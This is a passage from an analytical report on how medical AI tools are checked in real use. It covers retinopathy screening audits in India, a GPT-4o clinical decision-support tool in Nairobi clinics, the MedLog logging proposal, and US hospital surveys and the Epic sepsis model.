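The software also graded photographs that people could not read. The graders called 50 eyes ungradable, 21 of which had cataracts, but the software rejected only four of the 50. By the same reconstruction, it flagged three of the other 46 and graded 43 as having no retinopathy, although nobody could see those retinas properly. Patients with cataracts might also have needed treatment for them. The Thai clinics had the opposite problem, because the model there rejected photographs too readily and patients made unnecessary trips as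 a result.

### A monthly agreement score

While the Moga clinic was using the software, the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa every month. This statistic measures how far two readers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of eyes on which the software and the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each finds disease. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the reconstructed table, the software and the graders agree on 569 of 636 eyes, so pₒ = 0.895. The software finds disease in 19.0% of eyes and the graders in 28.9%, so pₑ = 0.190 × 0.289 + 0.810 × 0.711 = 0.631. Kappa is therefore about 0.71, close to the published 0.72.

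Between February and June, kappa rose from 0 to 0.71 for retinopathy and from 0 to 0.74 for image quality. Duggal and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the optometrist learning to take better photographs. This is plausible because lighting and power problems had made 26% of images ungradable until the team set up a darkroom and reinforced the equipment.

However, a kappa of 0 can also mean that the software gave every eye the same answer. If it had called every eye in one month healthy, kappa would have been 0 even if most of them were healthy. The image-quality scores are especially doubtful. The article gives an overall kappa of 0.69, but software that rejected four of 50 unreadable eyes and no readable ones would have a kappa of about 0.14.

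Kappa also combines missed cases and false alarms in one number. The software in the reconstructed table missed 65 diseased eyes and wrongly flagged two healthy ones. A product with the reverse pattern, two missed and 65 wrongly flagged, would have a similar kappa, 0.77, but would be far safer for a patient with retinopathy. Because kappa is the same whichever result counts as positive, it could not have revealed the apparent mix-up over sensitivity.

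The graders had already read 1,372 photographs, so publishing the four counts in the table each month would have required no further grading. The counts would have shown at once whether the software was missing disease.

### What happened to the referred patients

Staff in Moga could not check the software against what ophthalmologists later found. They telephoned the 64 people referred and reached 28, of whom nine had reportedly gone to an ophthalmologist. Of the 19 who had not, 11 cited the harvest season. Others mentioned time, money, illness or a lack of family support.

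Duggal and colleagues give the attendance rate as 14%, or 9 of 64, which assumes that none of the 36 people they could not reach attended. If all of them had, the rate would be 70%. The count of nine is also uncertain, because the article lists ten outcomes for these people, and five of the ten are visits to facilities without eye care.

Nine examinations provide very little information about accuracy. Even if ophthalmologists had confirmed disease in all nine patients, the true share of correct referrals could be as low as 66%. People with worse eyesight may also be more likely to make the journey, which would make the software's referrals look more accurate than they are. Because of partial verification, the clinic would still not learn about missed cases. A programme also cannot tell whether it has saved anyone's sight unless it knows who received treatment.

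Attendance at specialist appointments can improve. In a trial of 2,378 people at 24 Tanzanian hospitals, 35.9% of patients with referable disease saw a specialist within eight weeks of AI-supported screening, compared with 18.2% after standard screening, according to LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). ICEH's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports that Tanzania's health ministry plans to use AI in eye screening in several regions. But almost two-thirds of the patients with referable disease in the AI group still did not see a specialist within eight weeks, so a programme that relied on clinic visits for its accuracy data would lack results for most of the people it referred.

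### The Aravind audit

Aravind, a network of eye hospitals in southern India, uses ARDA, the Google system that researchers had also studied in Thailand, and had screened more than 600,000 people with it in Tamil Nadu. Long after the screening, Aravind arranged for stored photographs to be graded. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked roughly 1% of these patients, 4,537 people seen at 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023. Several members of the team work for Google or its sister company Verily.

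About once a quarter, the team drew a random sample of photographs, one per patient. Three ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 in the United States then graded each photograph. The sample included patients ARDA had cleared, so the audit could measure sensitivity without asking anyone to return to a clinic.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Severe or proliferative retinopathy | 97.0% | 96.4% |
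| Severe or proliferative retinopathy, or macular oedema | 95.9% | 94.9% |

ARDA graded four of the severe cases as moderate. Moderate disease also leads to a referral, so by the audit's count, ARDA referred every patient with severe retinopathy. It would have failed to refer 3.7% of the patients in the broader group with sight-threatening disease. The patients it would have missed all had macular oedema.

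These are good results, and they come from more than four years of ordinary use. But the graders found only 146 severe cases, so even with no missed referrals among them, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. Brant and colleagues estimate that at least 22,200 patients with severe disease have been referred since 2019. At a 2.5% miss rate, about 550 people in a group of that size would have gone home without a referral.

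The accuracy figures also leave out the hardest photographs. The team dropped images on which the three graders could not reach a consensus. Another 596 of the 4,537 images (13.1%) were ungradable even for the ophthalmologists. If severe disease was as common in those patients as in the rest, the 596 would include about 22 more cases, but nobody can confirm this from the photographs. ARDA rejected 947 images. It missed four severe cases at a sensitivity of 97.0%, which implies that the calculation included about 134 severe cases, not 146. The other 12 were probably among the images ARDA rejected.

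Aravind refers patients whose photographs are rejected, so rejection is a fairly safe error for those with severe disease. But ophthalmologists could read at least 351 of the 947 rejected images, and some patients without severe disease will have made an unnecessary journey. Rejection was more than twice as common among people over 60 (32.5%) as among younger people (14.9%), perhaps because cataracts are more common in old age. Sites could reduce the problem by taking up to three photographs per eye and using drops to widen the pupils if none was readable.

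Remote graders also see only what the camera captured. A photograph can miss disease at the edge of the retina, and it shows macular oedema less reliably than a scan of the retina's layers. The graders cannot tell whether the clinic gave the patient the right result or whether a referred patient reached a hospital.

### How one failing site could go unnoticed

Brant and colleagues combine the results from all 45 sites. The 146 severe cases average about three per site, so even if every site had screened the same number of people, chance alone would probably leave one or two sites with no severe case in the sample.

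Suppose a technician at one site keeps photographing the wrong part of the retina. The images are sharp, so ARDA accepts them, but it misses all three of the site's severe cases. If ARDA would otherwise have caught 130 of 134 cases overall, it now catches 127, and its sensitivity falls from 97.0% to 94.8%. That is well inside the audit's margin of error (92.6% to 99.2%), so the programme would have no reason to investigate.

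Calculating sensitivity separately for each site would not solve this. If ARDA caught all three cases at a site, its true sensitivity there could still be as low as 29%. With a true sensitivity of 50%, it would have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three.

A temporary fault is just as hard to find. The audit averaged about eight severe cases a quarter, so if a software update had lowered sensitivity for three months, the results from the other four years would have hidden it.

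Pooling the sites' results matters more because the sites have different safeguards. At Aravind's hospitals, an ophthalmologist examines every patient, and at its smaller vision centres an ophthalmologist reviews each case remotely, so a doctor can catch some of ARDA's mistakes. At the diabetes clinics, patients have only the photograph and ARDA's grade. Errors are least likely to be noticed there, so a separate result for those clinics would have been more useful than the overall average.

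The share of rejected images is much easier to monitor by site. The audit has about 100 photographs per site, enough to notice if one site's rejection rate is 40% when the average is 21%. The software also records rejections for every patient, without expert grading. But this check would miss the problem with the technician in the example, because the photographs are sharp. To find it, somebody has to look at images from that site, so the audit would have to select more images from sites with few other safeguards. How many to select is part of the question of which audit methods smaller programmes can afford.

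### Why the two programmes' results differ

These studies measured different things in different conditions, so they don't show that ARDA is much better than the product in Moga.

| | Moga | Aravind |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 1 | 45 |
| Period | February to June 2022 | January 2019 to July 2023 |
| Images checked | All, from 343 patients | Random sample, one from each of 4,537 patients |
| Eye drops to widen the pupils | No | If no photograph was readable |
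| Ungradable for human graders | 7.3% of eyes | 13.1% of images |
| Rejected by the software | 0.6% of eyes | 20.9% of images |
| Main sensitivity figure | 78.9% for referable disease | 97.0% for severe disease |

Severe disease is easier to see than moderate disease, so part of the gap between 78.9% and 97.0% comes from comparing different severities. Brant and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which versions of the same Google system found 89% to 93% of moderate or worse cases at Indian hospitals. That study used a camera from the same manufacturer as the one in Moga. On this closer comparison, the gap is about 10 to 14 percentage points rather than 18, although hospital staff may have taken better photographs.

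How the software handles poor images probably matters as well. ARDA rejected a fifth of the photographs, and its accuracy figures cover only images that were good enough to grade. The Moga product accepted almost everything, including blurred or dim images that a stricter product would have sent to a specialist. A stricter setting might have raised its measured sensitivity, but more patients would have needed an appointment, and few of those referred in the district are known to have kept theirs.

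Training data could be another factor, since ARDA's developers used some images from Indian hospitals. Two studies suggest how much this can matter. In both, field workers across India photographed eyes with handheld cameras without dilating patients' pupils. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, a product built on photographs of dilated pupils correctly identified only 63% of eyes with referable disease. In *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images*, a model trained on the field workers' own images reached a sensitivity of 94%. The second result is somewhat inflated because the researchers tested the model on images from the same sites that supplied its training data.

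Staff experience also differed. Aravind is an eye-care organisation, while the Moga clinic had just trained its optometrist. The graders may have applied different standards too. The Moga figures are based on only 109 eyes with referable disease, some of them from the same patients.

Testing both products on the same stored photographs, with the same graders, would separate the software's effect from most of these other factors. ICEH's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes such a comparison of four commercial products on images from Tanzania. Existing photographs from the Moga clinic and Aravind could be used for a similar test in India.

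## A language model in Nairobi clinics

A stored clinical note is weaker evidence than a stored photograph of the retina, because it contains only what the clinician chose to write down. This limitation affects the evidence on AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check clinicians' work at Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Physicians who reviewed the notes found fewer errors when clinicians had the tool, but a later randomised trial found no significant difference in how patients fared.

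### What triggers AI Consult and what it receives

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the tool works. The clinician types into Penda's electronic record during the visit. Whenever she leaves an important field (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications), the software sends what she has entered so far to GPT-4o. The answer takes less than three seconds on average and appears in one of three colours:

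- **Green** is a tick, meaning no concerns.
- **Yellow** is a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red** is a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician makes every decision herself. In one published example, a clinician diagnosed a vomiting toddler with tonsillitis, then added anaemia after a red alert flagged it in the child's blood test results.

Each request starts a new conversation. GPT-4o receives fixed instructions, including Kenyan guidelines and sample cases, along with the patient's age, sex, vital signs and other entries from that visit. It does not receive notes from earlier visits, even those to Penda. In another published example, the note on a 17-month-old with diarrhoea mentions treatment for vomiting the day before. GPT-4o had that information only because the clinician typed it.

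### Getting clinicians to respond

The first version of AI Consult, released in February 2024, gave advice only when clinicians requested it, which they did in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs automatically, but this alone changed little. At the start of its rollout, 35–40% of visits ended with at least one red warning unresolved. The rate was similar whether clinicians could see the warnings or Penda ran the tool silently.

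Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, and the software was often slow, so advice could arrive too late. Penda sped up the software and coached staff to write during the visit. It also appointed a champion in each clinic and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved red warnings compared with their colleagues'. That rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

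A clinician can clear a warning about a missing neck examination by examining the child or by only typing that the neck is soft, and this measure does not distinguish the two because the record looks the same. Korom and colleagues do not report anyone recording an examination they had not done, but ranking staff by how the model rates their notes gives them a reason to do so.

### Fewer errors in the notes

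From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The study compares 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians who had the tool with 18,990 visits to 49 who did not. The total of 39,579 visits is 270 fewer than the 39,849 in the abstract.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of the note from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers visits from March onward. Its error rates are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

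| | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9–40.5%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0–18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9–24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 12.7% (6.8–18.3%) |

These are useful gains on common errors. The share of visits with an inappropriate medicine fell from 59% to 52%, so care changed as well as the notes. However, physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with a kappa of only 0.22 to 0.29. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

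Physicians still found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the last treatment check was green, compared with 68% where it was red. Errors in tests were about as common when the check was green (31% of visits) as when it was red (29%).

The more basic problem is that the physicians judged the notes, which the tool changes. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A fuller note can earn a better score for diagnosis or treatment even if the patient gets the same care. For example, the share of visits with missing patient advice fell from 63% to 55%, but clinicians may have given more advice or only written down more of what they were already giving.

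### What happened to the patients

Penda calls patients eight days after a visit. In the 2025 study, it got answers for 38.5% of visits, and slightly fewer patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better. Patients' opinions are an imperfect guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

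*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of the tool at all 16 clinics from April to July 2025. The trial included 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Research staff telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 and kept trying those who did not answer. Six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, decided which reported events counted as treatment failure.

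| | 2025 rollout study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up calls | Day 8 | Days 3 and 14 |
| Reached | 15,249 of 39,579 visits (38.5%) | All but 90 patients (99%) |
| Outcome | Not feeling better | Treatment failure |
| With AI Consult | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Without AI Consult | 4.3% | 2.0% |

The trial reached far more patients partly because it enrolled only people who were willing and able to take calls. Neither study found a statistically significant difference. The trial's raw failure rate was slightly lower in the group without the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result probably reversed because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other.

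The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The AI group also lost more patients to follow-up, 61 compared with 29, a noticeable gap when each group had only about 100 failures.

Ratings of the notes improved again. Among 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC announced the results in June under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The headline is a fair description of the ratings, but several decisions the researchers counted directly did not improve. Clinicians with the tool newly diagnosed hypertension in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% without it, and there was no clear difference in malnutrition diagnoses or in antibiotic use for fever.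 Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost.

One explanation for the gap between notes and outcomes is that most primary care patients recover anyway, so better care has little effect within 14 days. Untreated hypertension, for example, would rarely cause harm in that time. Another explanation is that the notes improved more than the care did. Both explanations are probably partly true.

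The trial found no sign that the tool harmed patients, though it was too small to rule out rare harms. The panel judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu et al., 2026) reports less reassuring results from an earlier review, in which physicians checked 1,469 records from July to September 2024. They found harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), and 67 of these ended up in the final notes. In 118 other cases, the tool fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first draft.

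Penda's own audit of 100 cases from the early months had found no harmful advice. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the chance of finding none in the 99 usable cases would have been about 1 in 3,000. The two sets of reviewers must have applied different standards or seen quite different cases. Okumu (2026) also urges caution because of conflicting studies of the tool, in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*.

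### How shift differs when a model reads free text

When the Boston hospital changed its codes for heart rate, models trained on the old codes stopped receiving heart rates. A language model is much less sensitive to such changes. Penda's clinicians write "hob" for hotness of the body and "5/7" for five days, and they make spelling mistakes. The study's physicians needed a glossary to read the notes, but GPT-4o can usually interpret them. After 9 April 2025, the separate field for the main complaint was missing from the study's data, but the physicians could still find enough of the history in the free text to assess most of the visit.

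The 2024 review found invented content in 3.4% of records, most often because the model had expanded an abbreviation or drug name wrongly. Penda now specifies in its instructions to GPT-4o that Zefcolin is a cough syrup, not a cephalosporin antibiotic.

A change in what clinicians leave out is harder to handle. Structured records have blank fields, but free text often gives no sign that something is missing. If a note does not mention weight loss, the patient may not have lost weight, may have lost weight without mentioning it, or may never have been asked. When a clinic gets busier and its notes get shorter, GPT-4o receives different text for the same illnesses, an infrastructure shift that produces no error message.

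AI Consult can prompt clinicians to ask for more information, and it helped most with history-taking. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi heard an abnormal sound in an infant's heart and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a defect. She credits the tool and says she would have missed it on any other day.

But the tool can't flag every gap in a patient's history. An early version gave so many red alerts for missing history that Penda made it more lenient. Penda also stopped it from prompting for history that its clinicians do not routinely collect. Even with the tool, physicians found key details of the history missing from 59% of notes, compared with 69% without it.

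### Sound advice for the wrong patient

One of the green examples in GPT-4o's instructions is a 27-year-old man with a mild cough, a blocked nose, normal vital signs and clear lungs. Suppose a similar man comes to Penda. The clinician asks how long he has been ill, and he says five days, counting from when the cough got worse.

| | In the note | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Cough | 5 days | Two months, worse for 5 days |
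| Weight | 58 kg | 58 kg, down from 66 kg |
| HIV | Not mentioned | On treatment at a hospital HIV clinic |
| Earlier care | Not mentioned | Two courses of antibiotics from another clinic |
| Lungs | Clear | Clear |

The clinician diagnoses a cold and recommends rest, fluids and paracetamol. GPT-4o returns green. This is good advice for the patient as the note describes him, and it avoids an unnecessary antibiotic. But the actual patient needs a tuberculosis test because he has HIV, has lost weight and has been coughing for two months.

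Nobody in this example has made an obvious mistake. The man may not have mentioned his HIV because he fears stigma. Penda refers patients to other facilities to start HIV treatment, so the hospital holds the records of his HIV care and his earlier weight, and AI Consult cannot access them.

A physician who reviews the note later would probably approve it. Under the study's scoring form, a diagnosis gets full marks if it "fully aligns with the clinical picture", but the reviewer knows only what is in the note. The form's instructions are also not to expect long notes for a typical cold with normal vital signs, apart from warning signs in the history. A strict reviewer might take a point off the history because it doesn't mention weight loss, but would have no reason to call the diagnosis wrong. A second reviewer would see the same note and probably agree, which would raise their kappa without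 making either review more accurate.

The follow-up call might not reveal the error either. If the cold has cleared by day 8, the man may say he feels a bit better, and Penda will count the visit as a success. To discover the mistake, someone would have to question him again in more detail or see the hospital's records.

Real cases of this kind are hard to count for the same reason. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the 2025 study, and in three of them the tool could not have helped because the clinician had never entered the necessary detail or the patient had left early. Penda knew of these cases because somebody had noticed actual or possible harm.

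### Public clinics and Horizon1000

Penda has resources that public clinics may lack. It has used one electronic system for all its visits since 2017. Its clinics have laboratories and pharmacies on site, so test results and prescriptions go into the same record. The software company was willing to rewrite the tool while clinicians were using it. Penda also has a quality team that reads the model's outputs and coaches staff, and a call centre that follows up with patients.

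In Homa Bay, by contrast, staff recorded most patients without HIV on paper. If a nurse there typed up her register in the evening, AI Consult would give its advice after the patients had gone home. If a referral hospital kept laboratory results in separate software, GPT-4o would treat a completed test as one that was never ordered. A clinic without a quality team might not notice that clinicians were ignoring the red alerts, as many did at Penda in the first month.

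Public clinics might benefit more from the tool. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's high standards left little room for improvement. Penda's earlier reminder system, which used fixed rules instead of AI, had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. A clinic that starts at 40% has more errors to catch, but the tool can catch them only if the clinic's notes are complete enough, and clinics with poor care often have poor records too.

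Larger deployments will test this. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a $50 million programme of funding, technology and technical support. It aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in African countries by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That averages $50,000 per clinic. Running a model like Penda's would take very little of it, since a clinic with 60 visits a day would spend about $900 a year at $0.04 per patient. Computers, internet connections, record software and staff would cost far more.

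OpenAI attributes the slow progress of AI in health care to a gap between what models can do and how people use them. Penda's experience supports this, since the tool's effect on most kinds of error grew once managers began coaching. That experience also suggests that a programme should budget for coaches and follow-up calls as well as software.

### MedLog: a record of every use

A programme of that size would also need a record of its models' responses to clinicians. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard called MedLog, modelled on computer event logs. Korom is one of the paper's many authors. Under MedLog, software creates a record each time it runs a medical AI model, and can add to the record later. The table shows the record's nine fields and what they might contain for the man with the cough.

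| Field | For the man with the cough |
|---|---|
| Header | Time, event number and version of the MedLog standard |
| Model | GPT-4o and its exact version |
| User | Penda's record software and, if possible, the clinician |
| Target | The man's Penda patient number |
| Inputs | GPT-4o's instructions and the note |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Any reasoning or documents the model used |
| Outputs | Green, with the reason given |
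| Outcomes (when feasible) | Blank, unless somebody adds a later diagnosis |
| Feedback | A thumbs up, if the clinician clicked it |

Such records would show when a supplier changed the model, whether alerts became more common at one clinic, and whether notes got shorter. Penda's managers can already see the inputs, the outputs and the final notes. A common standard would let a ministry compare clinics that use different products.

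The researchers tried MedLog in four places. At an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, it logged 223,840 events for 212 patients over 114 days. The records showed that 16.5% of a warning system's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, so the unit stopped sending those alarms to physicians. They also showed a fault that staff could not see, in which the predicted risk fell as a patient's last laboratory result got older, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours.

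In New York, MedLog recorded 2.9 million events for a model that predicts whether patients will attend appointments, and the records showed that the model's predictions got worse in severe weather. The other two pilots were small. One followed 15 tetanus patients in Ho Chi Minh City, and the other covered automated reporting on sepsis care for 60 patients in San Diego.

Penda makes more than 8,000 model calls a day, or about three million a year, and the log of each call would contain health information linked to a named clinician or patient number. Someone has to store these records securely, control access to them and read them. To save space, Noori and colleagues suggest deleting older records on a schedule and keeping more detail for higher-risk events. They also suggest holding records temporarily before writing them to the main store, which should help where resources are limited.

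Keeping less detail on low-risk events could make missed cases harder to investigate. The man with the cough got a green tick, so his visit would be among the least likely to have a detailed record. Even a complete record would show a reasonable note and reasonable advice. The error would show only if somebody added his later tuberculosis diagnosis to the outcomes field, and the hospital that made the diagnosis would probably have him under a different patient number.

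## Who checks hospital models in the United States

Hospitals in the United States have more money and staff for checking AI against patients' outcomes than clinics in Nairobi or Homa Bay. In national surveys, most U.S. hospitals report checking at least some of their models, but independent hospitals check far less than members of large systems. The surveys contain little information about how good the checks are.

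### What hospitals report

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. It defines predictive AI as statistical or machine-learning software that classifies people or gives them a risk score, such as the chance of readmission. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used such software in their electronic health record, up from 66% in 2023. The share was 86% among members of multi-hospital systems and 37% among independent hospitals.

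Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% had evaluated at least a few models for accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and 74% had done so for bias, such as more false alarms in one racial group. After installation, 79% had evaluated or monitored models. A hospital that checked only one of its 20 models would count towards these figures. Only 58% monitored all or most of their models.

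A study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota seems to show less checking. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 61% of hospitals using models in 2023 had evaluated accuracy and 44% had evaluated bias. Both studies used the 2023 survey and counted 1,696 hospitals as users, as MedTech Dive reports for Nong's study. They probably differ in how many models a hospital had to check to be counted.

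| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Nong's study | 61% | 44% | Not asked |
| 2023, all or most models | 63% | 44% | Not asked |
| 2023, at least a few models | 80% | 73% | Not asked |
| 2024, all or most models | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| 2024, at least a few models | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| 2024, "don't know" | 15% | 21% | 18% |

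Nong's figures nearly match the second row. In a related paper, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Nong and two of Chang's co-authors counted a hospital as evaluating its models only if it evaluated most or all of them. A later paper, *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, describes the 61% as a share of 2,425 hospitals that use models, but 2,425 is the number of hospitals that answered the question about use.

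Chang and colleagues appear to have kept "don't know" answers in the denominator. If so, only about 3% of hospitals said they had not checked the accuracy of any of their models. Respondents who did not answer "yes" usually said they did not know. The respondent was typically the chief information officer, and if that person doesn't know whether anybody monitors the models, a warning from whoever monitors them may not reach the people who could act on it.

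Other limits make the figures hard to interpret. Hospitals reported on themselves, and only 51% responded in 2024. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for size, ownership and location, but hospitals that monitor their models may also be more willing to respond. The survey had no questions about how many patients a check covered, what it found or whether anyone acted on the result. A rural hospital could also answer "yes" if its parent system had tested the model at a city hospital, since the question accepts data from anywhere in the system.

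That wording may explain part of the gap between independent hospitals and system members, but the gap is large. In 2024, 76% of system members that used models had checked the accuracy of all or most of them, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. In 2023, the figures were 66% and 44%, so the national improvement came from system members.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report the newest survey but give no results on evaluation, so it does not show whether checking has improved since. In 2025, 69% of hospitals used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI, mostly to draft notes from recorded conversations. The 69% is not comparable with the earlier 71% because it includes software outside the record system. The figure for predictive AI within the record system was 57%, but that is not comparable either,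 because this time the researchers counted "don't know" as not using it.

### Why hospitals with vendor models check less

In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their record system vendor, and half had developed some of their own. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 24% relied entirely on their record system vendor in 2023. Nong's team found that hospitals that built models were more likely to evaluate them locally, and suggested that building and evaluating models need similar expertise.

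Hospitals that build their own models are plausibly better equipped to check them than hospitals that buy them. To measure a readmission model's sensitivity, an analyst has to retrieve the stored scores, link each one to the patient's outcome and define a readmission. Staff who have built a model have already done most of this work. A hospital that uses a vendor's model may have no one who can do it, and may assume that the vendor has tested the model.

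Hospitals can use a vendor's models and still check them. Epic sells the most widely used record system, and 90% of its customers that use predictive AI have models from their record vendor. Of these customers, 80% had checked accuracy for all or most models, compared with 52% of hospitals using other record systems. Epic's customers were also more likely to have developed their own models (56% against 38%). Independent hospitals used vendor models about as often as hospitals that belong to a system, but only 23% had built their own, compared with 55% of system members. Hospitals seem to be limited by a shortage of analysts and money, and those that lack both have little choice but to buy models.

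Nong's team also found that local evaluation was more common when hospitals used models to predict inpatients' risks than when they used them to automate billing or choose outpatients for follow-up. The researchers suspect that managers wrongly regard administrative uses as low-risk. A model that wrongly predicts that a patient will miss an appointment can still keep that patient from being seen on time.

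In 2024, 74% of hospitals named more than one group as accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Several groups may catch more errors than one would, or each may assume that another has done the evaluation.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted, shows what a hospital can miss if it relies on its vendor's tests. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. The first version of the model used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

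In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covered 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, substantially below what Epic had reported. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reported that the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients. These figures imply that only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified 183 who had not received timely antibiotics, the group for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

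Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the findings. One of the Michigan researchers replied that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Both sides could therefore have calculated their results correctly, and a hospital that saw only Epic's figure would not have known how much it depended on the definition.

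The timing of the predictions mattered just as much. The model's first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score rose once a doctor suspected sepsis and prescribed antibiotics. A test that includes these later scores counts the doctor's diagnosis as the model's success. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that a further evaluation, using only data from before patients had received treatment or tests, found the model no better than a coin toss.

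Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that published AUROCs for the first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

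Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four health systems. It performed better than the first version at all four. The first version's AUROC on the same patients was between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, the new version's AUROC fell by no more than 0.03.

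The next table shows how much the new version still varied. For each health system, the researchers chose the threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60%. The last row is calculated from their figures.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
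| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

A hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected, as with tuberculosis X-ray software. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. Hospitals differ in how fast they can draw and process blood, so the same model covers fewer patients where this takes longer. An AUROC calculated without those patients does not reflect that difference in coverage. Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that staff would have noticed without software.

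Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time the vendor's figures were close to the independent ones. But all four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, and Wong and colleagues cannot say how it performs without that step. Their definition of sepsis required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so if both the model and the doctors missed a patient's sepsis, they counted the patient as free of it.

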